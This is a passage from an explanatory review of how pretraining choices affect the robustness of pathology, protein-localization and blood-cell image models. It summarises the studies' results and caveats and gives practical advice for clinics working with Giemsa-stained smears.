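None of the fine-tuning images came from the five lymph node hospitals in the benchmark, so the improvement carried over to unseen sites. Performance on other tasks also rose slightly. For example, the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity increased from 0.398 to 0.411.

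The researchers all work at Waiv, a company that released two of the improved models but not the training method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that other groups therefore can't reproduce the procedure or apply it to the remaining models, and offers an open alternative.

The open method uses 91 scans of matching tissue, one for every combination of 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. The network receives a patch from one scan and must find the matching location among 900 patches from another. All 900 have the same stain and scanner, so the network can only identify the right one by its tissue. Unlike ordinary self-supervised training, this task does not reward the network for recognising the stain.

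It raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same index to choose which version of each model to keep. Accuracy also fell by about five points on one set of cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas. The models may have stopped using hospital clues that had inflated their scores, or they may have lost useful information about the tissue, and the experiments can't distinguish the two. Predicted probabilities became less reliable for four of the seven models, so a clinic that switched to an improved version would need to recheck its threshold.

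A malaria clinic could create similar pairs by photographing the same smears with two microscopes. The method needs no diagnoses, but nobody appears to have tried it on blood smears.

### Protein images

In 2021, Hua, Lu and Moses assembled CytoImageNet, a microscopy equivalent of ImageNet containing about 890,000 images with approximate labels. Pretraining on it gave features that were competitive with ImageNet's but not clearly better.

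Two studies from 2026 reached a similar result with OpenCell, a collection of 6,301 fluorescence images showing where 1,310 proteins sit inside human cells. *Generalization of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Protein Localization Across Microscopy Domains* (Isselmann, Göksu and Weinmann, 2026) compared DINO transformers pretrained on ImageNet with DINO transformers pretrained on about 118,000 images from the Human Protein Atlas. A follow-up, *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (Isselmann, Göksu and colleagues, 2026), added fine-tuning and a smaller transformer. The scores are macro-F1 for assigning proteins to 17 parts of the cell.

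| Pretraining images | Transformer | Without OpenCell training | With OpenCell training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Larger | 0.688 | 0.695 |
| ImageNet | Smaller | 0.665 | 0.701 |
| Human Protein Atlas | Larger | 0.682 | 0.705 |
| None | Larger | – | 0.631 |
| None | Smaller | – | 0.686 |

(The OpenCell training used no labels. In every case, the researchers then froze the network and trained a new head on labelled OpenCell images.)

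Scores typically varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between test folds, so the ImageNet and atlas networks were effectively tied. The smaller transformer trained only on OpenCell almost matched them, which makes the advantage of any pretraining seem much smaller than in the original study. The scores in the last column may also be slightly inflated, because the unlabelled training used 90% of the images and the test folds covered the whole collection.

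Matching the scale of the images mattered more in a test on 992 single cells. An atlas network pretrained on single cells scored up to 0.515, the best ImageNet network scored 0.459, and an atlas network pretrained on whole fields of view scored 0.411. The test covered only 61 proteins, so the advantage over ImageNet is uncertain. Neither study tested the networks on images from a different laboratory.

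### Blood-cell models at other laboratories

Foundation models for blood cells include DinoBloom, which was trained on 13 pooled datasets according to *CytoDINO* (2025), and RedDino, which specialises in red blood cells. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested both across several laboratories in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* They froze 15 networks, trained a linear head on white blood cells from one dataset, and tested it on three others. The table shows macro-F1 for five cell types.

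| Network | Pretraining images | Training dataset | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | Blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| DINOv2-B | Everyday images | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.993 | 0.616 | 0.571 | 0.439 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.980 | 0.357 | 0.416 | 0.304 |

Pretraining on blood cell images did not reliably prevent the problem. RedDino averaged 0.566 on the three other datasets, and DINOv2-B averaged 0.563. DinoBloom-L had the best score on the training dataset but ranked tenth of 15 on MLL23. Its pretraining had included images from all three of the other datasets, so its scores on them don't show how it would perform on images from a laboratory it had never seen.

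ResNet-50 did much worse than ViT-B, although both were pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The choice of network can therefore matter more than the choice between pretraining on photographs and pretraining on images of blood cells. But Sharma and Tapadiva kept every network frozen, so their results don't show how the networks would compare after full fine-tuning.

Laboratory signatures were as easy to detect here as in tissue. For 11 of the networks, the researchers chose equal numbers of each cell type from every dataset and trained a linear classifier to identify the dataset. It was right at least 99% of the time. The heads' confidence also became misleading outside the training dataset, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.35, compared with 0.004 on the training dataset.

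A correction that needs no labels recovered some of the lost accuracy. The usual version subtracts the average features of the new laboratory's images. When most of the cells are neutrophils, this mainly subtracts what neutrophils look like, and it lowered macro-F1 by 0.08 on one such mixture. Sharma and Tapadiva instead averaged the features within each predicted cell type, then gave every type equal weight. This raised macro-F1 by 0.059 on average, and the average across networks improved in all 18 combinations of dataset and cell mixture. A malaria clinic with few infected cells would face the same imbalance, though the method depends on reasonably good first predictions.

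### When to keep the ImageNet ResNet

For H&E-stained tissue, a pathology foundation model is usually the better starting point, preferably one with a good robustness score on similar tissue. An ImageNet ResNet is a sensible choice for a clinic that has Giemsa-stained smears, will fine-tune the whole network, and will use it only on its own patients. None of the blood-cell comparisons involved malaria parasites, so there is little reason to expect a specialised model to do better. ResNet-18 is also easier to run because it has only 11 million weights, while many pathology models have hundreds of millions.

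Another practical advantage of ImageNet pretraining is that public blood datasets can still serve as independent tests, whereas a model such as DinoBloom has already been trained on many of them.

A frozen ImageNet ResNet is a poor choice for a classifier that other clinics will use. A clinic building such a classifier should also try a transformer pretrained on photographs and a blood-cell model, and compare all three on labelled smears from a laboratory that contributed no data to their training or pretraining.
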